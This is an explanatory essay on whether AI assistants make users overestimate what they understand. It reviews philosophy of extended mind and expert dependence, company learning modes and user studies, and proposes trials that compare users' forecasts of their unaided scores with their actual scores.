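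Even if a person and an assistant together understand something, the person still has to know which of them holds what. If Otto thought he had the address in his head, he might leave the notebook at home. Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities people can take anywhere are "of interest in [their] own right". Clark also worries, according to New Scientist, that people who extend their minds with generative AI become vulnerable if it is unavailable, for example during a power cut. So the extended mind gives people a reason to worry less about how little they can do alone, but not about misjudging how much they can do.

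### Relying on what others know

Perhaps being wrong about how much you understand seldom does harm, because people get by perfectly well on what others know. The philosopher John Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, without having the evidence for either. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that beliefs like these are rational. If you have good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe something, you have good reason to believe it too, even if you couldn't follow the expert's evidence. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

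Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team searched millions of pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding them, or only the group knows, and its members should say "we know" instead of "I know". Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, agrees that experts depend on one another but denies that a layperson who trusts them has no evidence, which makes deference look even more ordinary.

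But Hardwig defends trusting experts, and people who overrate their own understanding are less likely to do that. Hardwig's rational layperson defers because they recognise that their own judgment is worse than the expert's, and they accept that an objection may be a bad one even when it still seems good to them. A boiler owner who wrongly thinks they understand heat pumps may trust their own objection and overrule the engineer. Deference also requires some reason to think the source is competent. Hardwig allows people to reject an expert who is biased or dishonest, and says that when the best experts disagree, a layperson should suspend judgment if they can.

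A whole field can also depend on its tools without noticing what it has lost. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three ways this could happen. A scientist whose AI model predicts something with 97% accuracy may think they can explain it, though the model may bear little relation to what produces the data. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools are good at testing. They may also believe that a tool has no point of view, or that it represents everyone's, when it reflects its developers and its training data. Something similar happened when online studies became popular, and social scientists came to rely more on asking people about themselves and less on measuring what they did.

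Messeri and Crockett argue from examples like this and do not measure how often scientists make these mistakes. They also say that some of the illusions are not unique to AI, and that the risk may be low when scientists use AI for emails or for code they could have written themselves. One could also reply, citing Hardwig's physicists, that science has long made progress through people who don't understand most of what they rely on. But somebody understood each part of the particle experiment, and the physicists met to argue about the analysis, whereas there may be nobody to argue with when an AI tool does the work.

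How much this matters depends on whether scientists can check the result some other way. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line whether or not anyone understands it, but no such check would reveal which questions researchers in a field have stopped asking. More accurate self-judgment would help a scientist who mistakes a good prediction for an explanation, but someone who knows exactly how well they understand their own model can still overlook a hypothesis that nobody is testing.

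### A doctor, a manager and a traveller

Suppose a hospital doctor looks up drug doses in an AI reference tool, and would get 95% of them right with it and 60% without it. If A is the aided score, U the unaided score and h the share of decisions for which the tool is available, then

Expected score = hA + (1 − h)U

If a doctor is right 95% of the time with an assistant and 60% without it, and the assistant is available 99% of the time, the doctor is right 94.65% of the time overall. A doctor who expects to be right 95% of the time is therefore almost exactly correct. But when the network is down, or a patient has stopped breathing and there is no time to type, the same doctor overestimates by 35 points.

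Fraundorf and colleagues argue that it may be "relatively benign" for doctors to mistake a tool's knowledge for their own if they will have the same tool on the job, because their self-judgments will still predict how well they do. This is true of the 99% of cases that are routine but not of emergencies, which are so rare that the doctor's average performance gives almost no sign of the problem.

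The idea of the extended mind doesn't help the doctor much here. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto keeps his belief while he is in the shower without his notebook, and that there would be a problem only if the notebook were often unavailable when he needed it. One time in a hundred is not often, so by their standard the doctor may well count as knowing the dose even when unable to give it.

The doctor also can't simply defer to the assistant, since the patient and the nurses are relying on the doctor. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is still a suitable ideal for experts, even if it isn't one for everybody. One reason to agree is that a second opinion is of little use to a patient if both doctors have repeated the same assistant's answer.

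The doctor is also likely to miss how much they have forgotten. In one experiment that Fraundorf and colleagues describe, people gave about the same estimates of what they would remember after a year as others gave for a week, unless the question used the word "forgetting". A doctor who looks up a dose every day also has few chances to find out that they no longer know it.

A manager might have to approve an assistant's plan for fitting out a warehouse. In the plan, builders pour a concrete floor on Monday and loaded forklifts drive over it on Thursday, although concrete takes weeks to reach full strength. Having the assistant at hand the whole time doesn't protect the manager, because the assistant made the mistake. If the manager asks it to check the plan, it may find the error or repeat it.

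Treating the manager and the assistant as one thinker makes matters worse, because a tool becomes part of someone's mind partly through their accepting its output automatically, and someone who has to approve that output can't do so. Hardwig would sensibly advise asking someone who knows about concrete, but the manager will do that only if they realise they can't judge the floor schedule themselves. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that people trust AI more outside their own expertise, where they are least able to catch its errors.

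The third case is a traveller who asks an assistant when the last train leaves, and catches it. Clark and Chalmers would not count the assistant as part of this person's mind, since they say that consulting a guidebook once would hardly give Otto a lasting belief. Whether or not it counts, relying on a usually accurate source for a train time is the kind of dependence that Hardwig defends. If the assistant gives the wrong time, the traveller is stranded because of that error, not because they overrated their understanding of railways.

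### Which judgment has to be accurate

Preventing people from overestimating their understanding can do more harm than the overestimate itself, so assistants should not always try to prevent it. If the assistant made the traveller explain the timetable first, the traveller might miss the train, and many people would find the requirement paternalistic. A good textbook also leaves some readers overconfident, but few people would want its author to have written it less clearly.

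Unlike a textbook, an assistant can ask what someone is going to do with an answer and respond accordingly. It therefore seems reasonable to expect less of assistants than the original conclusion demanded. They should avoid inflating a person's sense of their own understanding when that person is about to act on it, a mistake would be serious, and the person would be unlikely to notice the mistake in time.

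| Situation | What the person needs to judge accurately |
|---|---|
| Getting one fact, like the traveller | Whether the answer they got with the assistant is right |
| Routine work with the tool available, like most of the doctor's | How good their aided answers are, and when they know enough to answer without looking something up |
| An emergency, an exam or a place with no signal | What they can do without the assistant, while there is still time to practise |
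| Approving a plan, like the manager | Which parts of the plan may be wrong, and whether they know enough to approve it |
| Teaching or advising someone else | Whether they could explain the subject, and whether they know enough to give an opinion |

The manager has to know which steps are wrong, as well as estimate accurately how many are, because knowing that one step in 20 is wrong doesn't identify the floor as the mistake.

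Teachers, doctors asking patients to consent to an operation, and others who have to explain things need most directly to judge accurately whether they could. This judgment can also help people who never have to explain anything. A manager who tries to explain why builders wait weeks before loading a concrete floor, and can't, has a reason to call an engineer before approving the plan.

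## What an assistant can do to keep self-judgment accurate

If the boiler owner tells an assistant that next month they will be sizing radiators at a cottage with no phone signal, the assistant can help them find out what they can do alone while there is still time to practise. Researchers and companies have tried or proposed several ways of doing this, and the table shows how each might sound in a conversation about heating.

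| Behaviour | What the assistant might write | What the owner can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an answer or forecast first | "Before I explain, why do you think a heat pump does worse in a hard frost?" | What they knew before reading the explanation |
| Asking them to explain back | "Without scrolling up, tell me how heat gets from the cold air outside into your house." | Which steps they can't reconstruct |
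| Giving a hint before the solution | "You've measured the floor. What else affects how fast this room loses heat?" | How far they can get with a little help |
| Quizzing | "If the compressor stopped but the fans kept running, would the house still get heat from outside?" | Whether they can apply the explanation to a new case |
| Comparing their reasoning with its own | "You said the pump makes heat, as a toaster does. How could it then give out three times as much heat as the electricity it uses?" | Where their idea goes wrong |
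| Saying what the explanation leaves out | "I haven't explained why squeezing a gas heats it, or how to choose a pump for your house." | What they would still need to learn |

An assistant has to ask for the user's own answer before explaining, because once users have read the explanation, they can't find out what they would have said without help. In research on web search, having to write down an answer first lowered people's predictions of how they would score without help, but a six-second pause did not. The assistant therefore has to wait for an actual answer, even a bad one.

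People can miss gaps in their understanding even when they explain something, but an assistant can read the explanation and point them out. If the assistant's own answer is still on the screen, people can scroll up and reread it when asked to explain it, as one participant in the Deep3 study (described below) did. Rereading is a reasonable way to study, but a poor test of what someone can do alone.

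An owner who gets hints still does some of the work, but doesn't find out how much of it they could do alone. The Turkish students whose tutor gave hints learned as much as students without AI, yet thought they had done better on the exam. An owner who has sized nine radiators with a hint for each should try the tenth without one.

A quiz gives the owner a score to compare with their forecast and can teach them something. Eleftheriou and colleagues cite work by Roediger and Karpicke showing that people learn more by retrieving information from memory than by studying it again. The quiz is a better guide to how the owner will do at the cottage if it comes a few days after the explanation, when the wording is no longer fresh.

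Comparing the user's reasoning with the assistant's helps when the user has a definite wrong idea. In research by Buçinca and colleagues, an AI system predicted what a person would probably answer and explained how its own choice differed. This improved people's decision-making without making them less accurate. A conversational assistant can ask for the user's answer instead of predicting it.

Saying what an explanation leaves out requires the least effort from the owner, who only has to read another sentence. The evidence for it is indirect but encouraging. Mattes and Pieschl's participants lowered their inflated self-ratings after seeing the grading scheme, and an assistant that listed the missing parts would give the owner similar information.

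### Deep3: three ways of slowing an answer down

Eleftheriou and colleagues compared three of these behaviours in Deep3, a chat application they built after interviewing 16 students. They randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to one of four versions, with only about 21 people in each group. The baseline version gave a single, comprehensive answer. Another, called future-self explanations, answered briefly, asked people to explain the answer in their own words, and gave feedback on their explanations. A contrastive version offered counterarguments and plausible wrong answers for people to respond to. The last version gave guided hints and withheld the solution until people had made an attempt.

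Everyone used their version to learn a university-level concept in six to eight minutes and to solve a coin-weighing puzzle in 10 to 15 minutes. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question. A researcher graded the answers out of 3 for the concept and out of 4 for the puzzle.

On the concept, the baseline group rated its understanding at 4.65 on average and scored 1.90. The group that explained the concept back rated itself at 4.32, the lowest of any group, and scored 2.36. With both scales converted to 0–100, the baseline group rated itself at 91 and scored 63, a gap of 28 points, while the explain-back group rated itself at 83 and scored 79, a gap of 4. About a third of the reduction came from lower ratings and the rest from better answers, so the gap seems to have narrowed mainly because participants who explained back learned more.

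Of the four versions, explaining back gave the closest match between ratings and grades, but this doesn't show that it made people well calibrated. As in the Tehran course, a rating of understanding is not a predicted grade, and matching averages can hide large individual errors. Eleftheriou and colleagues did not test whether the gap between ratings and grades differed between groups. They report an "underconfidence effect" in the explain-back group, but 4.32 out of 5 is not a low rating, and on the stretched scales it is still slightly too high.

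They did test the grades. The next table gives each group's advantage over the baseline in standard deviations, with the p-value in brackets. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the version had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Version | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining back | 0.74 (0.073) | 0.70 (0.097) |
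| Contrasts | 0.32 (0.970) | 0.74 (0.080) |
| Guided hints | 0.56 (0.254) | 1.14 (0.002) |

Only the effect of guided hints on the puzzle is significant. All six differences favour a Deep3 version, but they aren't independent evidence because they all use the same 21 or so baseline participants. If those participants happened to be weak students, every version would look good.

The baseline gave longer answers than the other three versions and didn't let people ask for summaries and quizzes, so the quizzes could have produced some of the improvement. The paper also describes the baseline inconsistently. One passage uses it to illustrate the difficulty of learning "without AI support", but elsewhere it is a standard chatbot, and its users complained about the AI's long answers. It was almost certainly a chatbot, so the study doesn't show how accurately people would have judged themselves without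 AI.

### Telling people how they have been using the assistant

An assistant can also leave its answers unchanged and tell people how their requests have affected the practice they get. *Designing Against Deskilling* calls this metacognitive feedback. If the boiler owner had asked for the finished figure for a room, the assistant might point out afterwards that they had read the calculation without doing any of it, then ask whether they could have named the first step.

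The experiment took place in August 2026 with 704 adults in the UK. They practised ten problems in fraction arithmetic, saw the correct solution after each, predicted their score on a six-question test, and then took the test without AI. One group practised alone. The other four had an assistant that explained the method by default and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked. After each problem, two of these four groups received a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. The instructions for writing the notes forbade praise, blame and advice, because the researchers wanted to see what people would choose to do once they knew how they had been working.

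Another way to discourage people from asking for answers is to penalize them for it. Two groups, one of which also got the feedback, earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Unaided test score | Questions by which they underestimated their score | AUC |
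|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 65% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% | 0.55 | 0.72 |

Feedback cut requests for full answers and raised test scores, each by about five percentage points, averaged over the groups with and without points. In the researchers' main analysis, it roughly halved the odds of asking for the full answer (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test question right by half (1.51). These results are uncertain because the researchers tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted, and the 95% margins of error just reach "no effect" for requests (0.22 to 1.00) and include it for test scores (0.98 to 2.33). The points had no clear effect on either outcome, though people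 who could lose them used the assistant less.

About as many people asked for a full answer at least once with feedback alone (38%) as with neither feedback nor points (39%). But feedback seems to have made them less likely to ask again straight away. After asking for one full answer, people asked for the next one 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it.

None of this made people better at judging themselves. Feedback raised their forecasts and their scores by about a third of a question each (the forecasts are the scores minus the errors in the table), so the error stayed about the same. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones didn't clearly change either. An assistant can therefore change how people practise, and possibly how much they learn, without making their self-judgment more accurate.

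Feedback could do little to correct overconfidence in the experiment, since no group was overconfident on average. This may be because everyone had just seen the correct solutions to ten problems and knew how many they had got wrong. People who ask an assistant about heat pumps rarely get that information. A fairer test would withhold the solutions from some participants and see whether feedback on their use of the assistant brought their forecasts closer to their scores.

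### The learning modes that companies offer

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer modes that guide people towards an answer. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a mixture of guiding questions, hints, quizzes and prompts to reflect. The mode ran on written instructions to the model, which let OpenAI change it quickly but, by the company's account, made its behaviour somewhat inconsistent. Users could switch it on and off mid-conversation. Parents and schools could not enforce it at launch, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning*.

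A July 2026 update to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced that parents can make study mode the default whenever a teenager starts a new chat. In August, the company introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version can detect when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on homework and redirect them to study mode. Families can also set hours when study mode is on by default, while adult users still choose for themselves whether to use it.

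Google's equivalent is Guided Learning, which Heymans (2025) introduced in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, arguing that understanding takes more than a single answer. Users switch it on in Gemini's prompt box (Engadget, *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students*), and it was still free in July 2026 (Tech & Learning, *Gemini’s Guided Learning Mode From Google AI*). Google has since added study notebooks, which come closer to checking what people know. Google's *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning* describes how students start with a diagnostic quiz, and Gemini plans lessons around the gaps and revises them after later quizzes. A student who thinks they already know a topic would find out before the first lesson whether they do.

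Anthropic first introduced a learning mode for Claude at universities. Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* says this mode asks questions to help students find answers themselves. Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reports that the company later offered it to everyone as a "Learning" style that users can turn off at any time. Programmers got a related mode in which Claude summarises its decisions while it works. These summaries are more like explanations than tests, so they could leave programmers feeling that they understand code they couldn't have written.

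OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports the company's trial of study mode, in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those who used ordinary web search and YouTube. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, where some students had technical problems. The comparison group had no AI, so the trial doesn't show whether study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published no long-term results by March 2026.

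OpenAI reported exam scores from the trial but not how well students judged their own knowledge. The closest independent evidence is mixed. Students who used the hint-giving tutor in Turkey were too optimistic, while those who used guided AI in Tehran were fairly accurate on average. A company could learn a lot by asking students in its next trial to predict their exam scores.

### What the extra questions cost

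Learning modes take longer, as the University of Pittsburgh warns users of Claude's learning mode, but it is less clear how much longer. Eleftheriou and colleagues write that people who explained the material back finished the concept task significantly faster than the baseline group. That would be surprising, since they had extra work to do, and the paper's statistical tables don't show which group was faster.

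People also get annoyed when an assistant withholds answers. In one conversation from *Designing Against Deskilling*, a participant gave two wrong values, and each time the assistant told them to redo the subtraction without saying how. The participant then asked for the answer. Kobler and colleagues compared two tutors in the same biochemistry course, one that gave answers when students pressed for them and a stricter one that kept asking questions until students showed they understood. On a scale from 0 to 1, students' resistance to guidance was 0.16 with the flexible tutor and 0.33 with the strict one. Students used the strict tutor later in the semester, when they were probably more tired and closer to exams, so strictness may not fully explain the difference.

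Effort doesn't have to be unpleasant. Users of Deep3's contrastive version reported the highest mental demand of any group and the lowest frustration. However, the questions were optional, and users answered on average fewer than one of the two or three they saw per task. Optional questions may not help the people who need them most, but compulsory ones may drive those people away. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites research in which students got around restrictions when an unrestricted assistant was available, and in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system.

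Another problem with an optional learning mode is that the people who most overestimate their understanding may be the least likely to use it, even though it could correct their error. People turn on a learning mode when they think they have something to learn. Someone who has just read a clear account of heat pumps and believes they understand it sees no reason to turn it on.

An assistant could also make people underestimate what they understand. Since failing to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of other things, an assistant that keeps exposing gaps may lead the boiler owner to pay an engineer for a calculation they could do themselves. The owner might also rely on the assistant more. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who felt less able to do fractions without AI asked for full answers more often. They were also worse at fractions, so they had good reason to ask, but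 designers should still be wary of assuming that less confident users will be more independent. Eleftheriou and colleagues worry that people will abandon a tool that makes them feel less capable, and suggest combining corrections with encouragement. Telling the owner exactly which steps they got right would be more useful, because they can't learn anything about what they know from encouragement that doesn't depend on their answer.

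Another objection is that adults have not asked for a teacher. In Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*, the product manager Nupur Jain says that knowing how to reach an answer matters more than the answer itself. That is often true for a student but false for a traveller with a train to catch, and someone filling in a tax return should decide for themselves. An assistant that withholds an answer to teach someone overrides their decision about how to spend their time, even if they would learn something.

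This objection is much stronger against withholding an answer than against adding information to it. The owner can ignore a sentence saying that the explanation skipped the sizing of the pump. Feedback about how someone uses the assistant falls in between. *Designing Against Deskilling* suggests that an assistant might tell someone it has solved the same kind of maths problem for them five times that week and offer practice on the step it has been doing. A student with an exam coming up may be grateful, but an accountant who doesn't intend to learn integration may feel watched.

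### When to step in

The costs are easiest to justify when people want to learn, or when they will have to act without the assistant. Let q be the chance that this is true of the person asking, B the average benefit to them if it is, and c the cost of the interruption, which everybody pays. Then the interruption is worth making on average when

q > c / B

Suppose that explaining an answer back to the assistant takes three minutes and saves half an hour of trouble for a user who later has to manage alone. Asking for it is then worthwhile if more than 10% of users will be in that position. A sentence about what the explanation leaves out takes about five seconds to read, so even if it saves only five minutes, the threshold is just under 2%. These numbers are invented, but the second threshold would still be lower if they were quite inaccurate. This suggests that assistants could state the limits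 of an explanation fairly routinely and keep the demanding exercises for people who have shown some sign of needing them. The calculation also leaves out fairness, since if 20% of users later have to manage alone, the other 80% spend three minutes explaining back without benefiting.

Estimating q is hard because people with different needs can ask the same question. "What size of radiator does a 12-square-metre bedroom need?" could come from a homeowner about to order one, an apprentice heating engineer practising for an exam, or the boiler owner on the way to the cottage. An assistant can judge fairly reliably how much help someone is asking for. *Designing Against Deskilling* presents a program that classifies requests as guidance, partial results or full answers, and it agreed with the intended label in all 198 invented conversations set aside for testing. Working out why someone is asking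 is much harder. When Kobler and colleagues used language models to spot students working on assignments, the models flagged 72% of conversations in one medical course, while human readers found only 7%. Students in that course were practising with past exam questions, which look a lot like homework.

Assistants could often ask, "Do you just need the figure, or do you want to be able to do this yourself?" The question takes a few seconds to answer and leaves the decision with the user. *Designing Against Deskilling* recommends something similar for homework, where the assistant briefly explains the concept and then lets the user choose between trying the problem and seeing the full solution. The question would become tiresome if the assistant asked it with every answer, so the assistant should remember the reply for the rest of the task and ask again only when something changes, such as when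 the user mentions an exam.

People can also answer honestly and be wrong, because they don't know what they will need. When the owner first asked about radiators, they only wanted to heat their own house, and a sensible assistant would have given them the figures. By the time their sister made her request, the owner had nine correct answers and no idea how many they could have reached alone. An assistant that still had the conversation could then have helped by giving them one of the ten rooms again, without the answer, before they agreed to go.

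## Testing an assistant for its effect on users' self-knowledge

A company that adds quizzes or hints to an assistant still has to find out whether they help users judge their own understanding more accurately. Its usual accuracy benchmarks won't show this, because they only score the assistant's responses to questions with known answers. Two assistants that explain heat pumps equally well would get the same score, even if people who used the first came away thinking they could size a radiator alone and people who used the second knew they couldn't.

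Users may give an assistant high satisfaction ratings because it made them feel they understood. Kobler and colleagues looked at ten recent papers that tested educational AI systems with real students, and nine relied on satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of how much they had learned. Students who misjudge their learning will also misreport it, so these reports can't reveal the error. Kobler and colleagues also found no correlation between satisfaction and how well a conversation served its teaching purpose in a separate set of conversations where students had rated each reply.

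### A trial that could detect the effect

To measure the effect, a researcher has to ask people how well they will do alone, test them alone, and compare their error with that of similar people who learned in another way. A trial about heat pumps could go like this:

1. Participants answer a few questions about heat pumps and forecast their score on a longer test, without any help.
2. A computer assigns each person at random to learn from the assistant, from the same content as plain text, or from a web search. Everyone has the same amount of time.
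3. Participants put everything away. They forecast their score on the test they are about to take, their score on a similar test in a week, and their grade for explaining how a heat pump works.
4. They write the explanation and take the first test under supervision.
5. A week later, they take the second test and write another explanation.
6. Graders who don't know which group each person was in mark the explanations.

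Comparing assistant users with the plain-text group measures the effect of using the assistant beyond that of reading its words, as in the experiment that presented identical texts through ChatGPT and on a page. The researcher can match the content by giving each reader the answers that the assistant wrote for someone else. Comparing assistant users with the web-search group measures the effect of using an assistant instead of a search engine. Searching also raises people's opinion of what they can explain, so an assistant could look harmful compared with plain text but harmless compared with web search. Because search engines now show AI answers too, OpenAI turned off AI-generated overviews for the comparison group in its trial of study mode.

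The forecast question must state the test conditions: "You will answer 20 questions with no assistant, no internet and no notes. How many will you get right?" Participants should also see a sample question and the grading scheme, so that the researcher doesn't mistake a disagreement about standards for overconfidence. Researchers can ask for forecasts about single facts or about a whole passage, as *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* explains. The main result here requires a forecast of the whole score. A confidence rating for each answer during the test would also show whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

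The researcher should ask for the forecast right after the learning period. People forecast more accurately after a delay, as *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* also describes, so the error might shrink by the next day. But in ordinary use, people would already have decided by then that they knew enough and stopped asking questions.

The experiment at Middlebury College by Contractor and Reyes shows that most of such a test is practical. They paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 97% came back. Three or four graders with advanced degrees marked each essay without knowing the writer's group. Graders might have recognised phrases typical of ChatGPT, but software that detects AI-written text found no clear difference between the groups' unaided essays. The main omission was that students did not predict their scores before the test.

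### The forecast gap

The forecast gap is the forecast of the unaided score minus the score itself. The trial's main result is how much the assistant changes it:

Effect = (forecast − score with the assistant) − (forecast − score in the control group)

Suppose the control group reads plain text, and the researcher tests three assistants, with these average results out of 100:

| Group | Forecast | Score | Gap | Effect on the gap | Effect on the score |
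|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 65 | 60 | +5 | | |
| Assistant A | 80 | 60 | +20 | +15 | 0 |
| Assistant B | 70 | 68 | +2 | −3 | +8 |
| Assistant C | 45 | 45 | 0 | −5 | −15 |

Assistant A's users learned as much as the readers but thought they had learned far more. Assistant B's users were also more confident than the readers, but their higher scores fully justified the extra confidence. A researcher who looked only at forecasts would have criticised both assistants.

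Assistant C has the smallest gap because its users know exactly how little they have learned, but nobody should want an assistant that teaches so little. A company that reported only the gap could make its assistant look good by having it teach badly and tell users so. The company therefore has to report the unaided score as well.

A test also has to report the gap between self-estimates and actual performance in each group, because a negative effect isn't always an improvement. Amanlou and colleagues' study of a statistics course in Tehran illustrates this, although it collected ratings of understanding instead of forecasts and did not assign students at random. On the fourth topic, students without AI overrated themselves by 17 points, and students with unrestricted AI underrated themselves by 14. The effect was about −32, but the two groups' average errors were almost the same size. With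 guided AI the gap was −1, so the effect of −18 was an improvement in the average. Conversely, if the control group underestimates itself, as the Middlebury students did, an assistant with a positive effect could make people more accurate.

Averages can hide large individual errors, so the researcher should also report the average size of those errors, ignoring their direction, and how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

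### Sample size, ceilings and the effect of asking

The number of people needed depends on how much individual gaps vary. In the second law-school-test experiment, the margin of error implies a standard deviation of about four questions out of 20, or 20 points out of 100. To have about a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

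If the standard deviation is 20 points, a trial needs 28 people per group to detect assistant A's 15-point effect, 256 to detect a 5-point effect and 711 to detect assistant B's 3-point effect. A small trial can therefore detect a very misleading assistant, but it can't show that an assistant is harmless. Using the initial test and forecast to account for existing differences between people would reduce these numbers somewhat.

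A trial needs more participants if it assigns whole classes instead of individuals. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), researchers randomised 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in total. They estimated that Guided Learning raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, though the true effect was plausibly between 0.03 and 0.49. By a rough calculation, assigning about 290 students individually would have given the same precision.

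Some people may also not use the assistant they are offered. About 70% of the Middlebury students who were allowed AI used it. If the same share of people used assistant A, and it had no effect on the rest, the measured effect would be 10.5 points instead of 15. Comparing only the people who chose to use it would be worse, because they may have judged themselves differently to begin with.

The researcher should decide in advance whom to exclude, and should never exclude people based on their confidence. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), an experiment on how seeing AI answers affects people's own answers and confidence, left 203 of 1,364 people out of its main sample because they had reported more than 50% confidence on more than five of ten questions. A similar rule here would remove many of the people this trial is meant to study.

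An easy test would make every assistant look safe, because people who score near the maximum have little room to overestimate their scores. Self-ratings can also start too high to show an effect. In the Deep3 experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, users of the ordinary chatbot already rated their understanding near the top of the scale, so an even more flattering assistant could hardly have raised their ratings.

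*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi, shows how a harder question can help in comparing tutors. After tutoring, 95% of students overcame their original mistake, whether they had a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model with a human checking its messages. That left little room for a difference to appear. On the first question of the next topic, 66% of students with LearnLM and 61% of those with a human tutor were right, though this difference could be due to chance.

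Multiple-choice tests make people who know little about a subject look too modest if they forecast only the answers they expect to know, because they will also guess some correctly. The Middlebury students rated their initial knowledge at about 1.5 out of 10 but got 30% of the first questions right, probably in large part by guessing. Testers can avoid this problem by telling people how many points guessing is worth or by using open questions.

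Asking for a forecast can change what people do, which psychologists call reactivity. People who expect a test may study harder, and estimating their knowledge may make them notice what they don't know. If this affects every group equally, it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's gap from another's. But the groups may respond differently, because only people using an assistant can ask it for a quiz. The researcher can check by omitting the first forecast for a random half of each group, and by having some people take the tests without making any forecast.

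The first test can affect results on the second by giving people practice and showing them gaps in their knowledge, so some participants should take only the later one. If participants are asked to forecast next week's score, they also learn that a test is coming. Contractor and Reyes kept their second round of tests secret, and only 5% of students looked up anything about the topic in between. A researcher who wants the forecast can't keep the test secret and has to ask people afterwards whether they studied.

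### What existing evaluations measure

The benchmarks closest to this subject grade what the assistant writes. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,000 simulated requests to test six behaviours that could help people stay in control of their lives, including encouraging learning. In the learning tests, an imaginary student asks the assistant for guidance on a problem without giving away the answer. A second AI model grades the reply, starting from 10 points and making deductions such as 7 for a complete solution and 4 for asking no guiding questions. When a student asked why a statistic called adjusted R-squared kept falling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment and scored 10, while Claude 3 Haiku explained the reason and scored 0.

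A high score shows that the assistant left the student some work to do, but not what the student then believed about their own ability. The Turkish students whose tutor gave hints were too optimistic about their exam, though the tutor's replies would probably have scored well on this benchmark. The prompts contain explicit requests for guidance, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an assistant detects that someone needs it. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people grade some of the replies, but these people weren't using the replies to learn. The researchers present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and suggest randomised trials of the behaviours it measures.

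Tutoring benchmarks have the same limit. *MathTutorBench* (2025) uses a model trained to recognise good teaching to compare an assistant's replies with those of real teachers. *MMTutorBench* (2025) has a model grade replies on six criteria, including whether the tutor stops short of the full solution. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) instructs its grading model to prioritise how well a reply supports learning, but the model can judge this only from the text. *MathTutorBench* partly allows for this limit, since one of its stated purposes is to help researchers choose which models to study with people.

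Kobler and colleagues grade the student's side of the conversation, for example by how often students reject a hint and demand the answer. When GPT-5 judged each exchange separately, its scores on three such measures correlated between 0.59 and 0.72 with human scores. These measures help show whether students use a tutor as its designers intended. But they may not show whether students overestimate their own understanding, because a student who demands an answer may know that they couldn't have found it.

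AI companies' own trials test people, but mostly not on how accurately they judge their own understanding. In March 2026, OpenAI described a set of tools for measuring learning over time, which its partners were trying out with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. The tools track "metacognition", defined as how often and how well learners plan, reflect on and monitor their studying. A student can reflect often and still be wrong about what they know. The tools also include standard questionnaires, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention comparing the scores students predict with the scores they get.

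OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that ChatGPT improved students' work on a business problem. In the trial, Mariani, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 1,053 first-year students access to ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The quality of work that students do with ChatGPT doesn't measure what they could do alone.

In the Sierra Leone trial, an outside company wrote the tests for Google, and researchers analysed 113,344 messages between students and Gemini. Only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution. Google's Zoubin Ghahramani wrote in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026) that the company wants future trials to examine metacognition more deeply. Asking students to predict their scores on the existing tests would take each of them less than a minute.

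| Evaluation | What it grades or tests | User's judgment of their own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| *HumanAgencyBench* and the tutoring benchmarks | The assistant's replies | None |
| Kobler and colleagues | Students' messages | None |
| OpenAI's study mode trial | Exam scores | None reported |
| Google and Eedi | Answers after tutoring | None reported, only ratings of helpfulness |
| Google in Sierra Leone | Unaided tests, transcripts | None reported |
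| Contractor and Reyes | Unaided tests and essays | Ratings, and a guess after the test |
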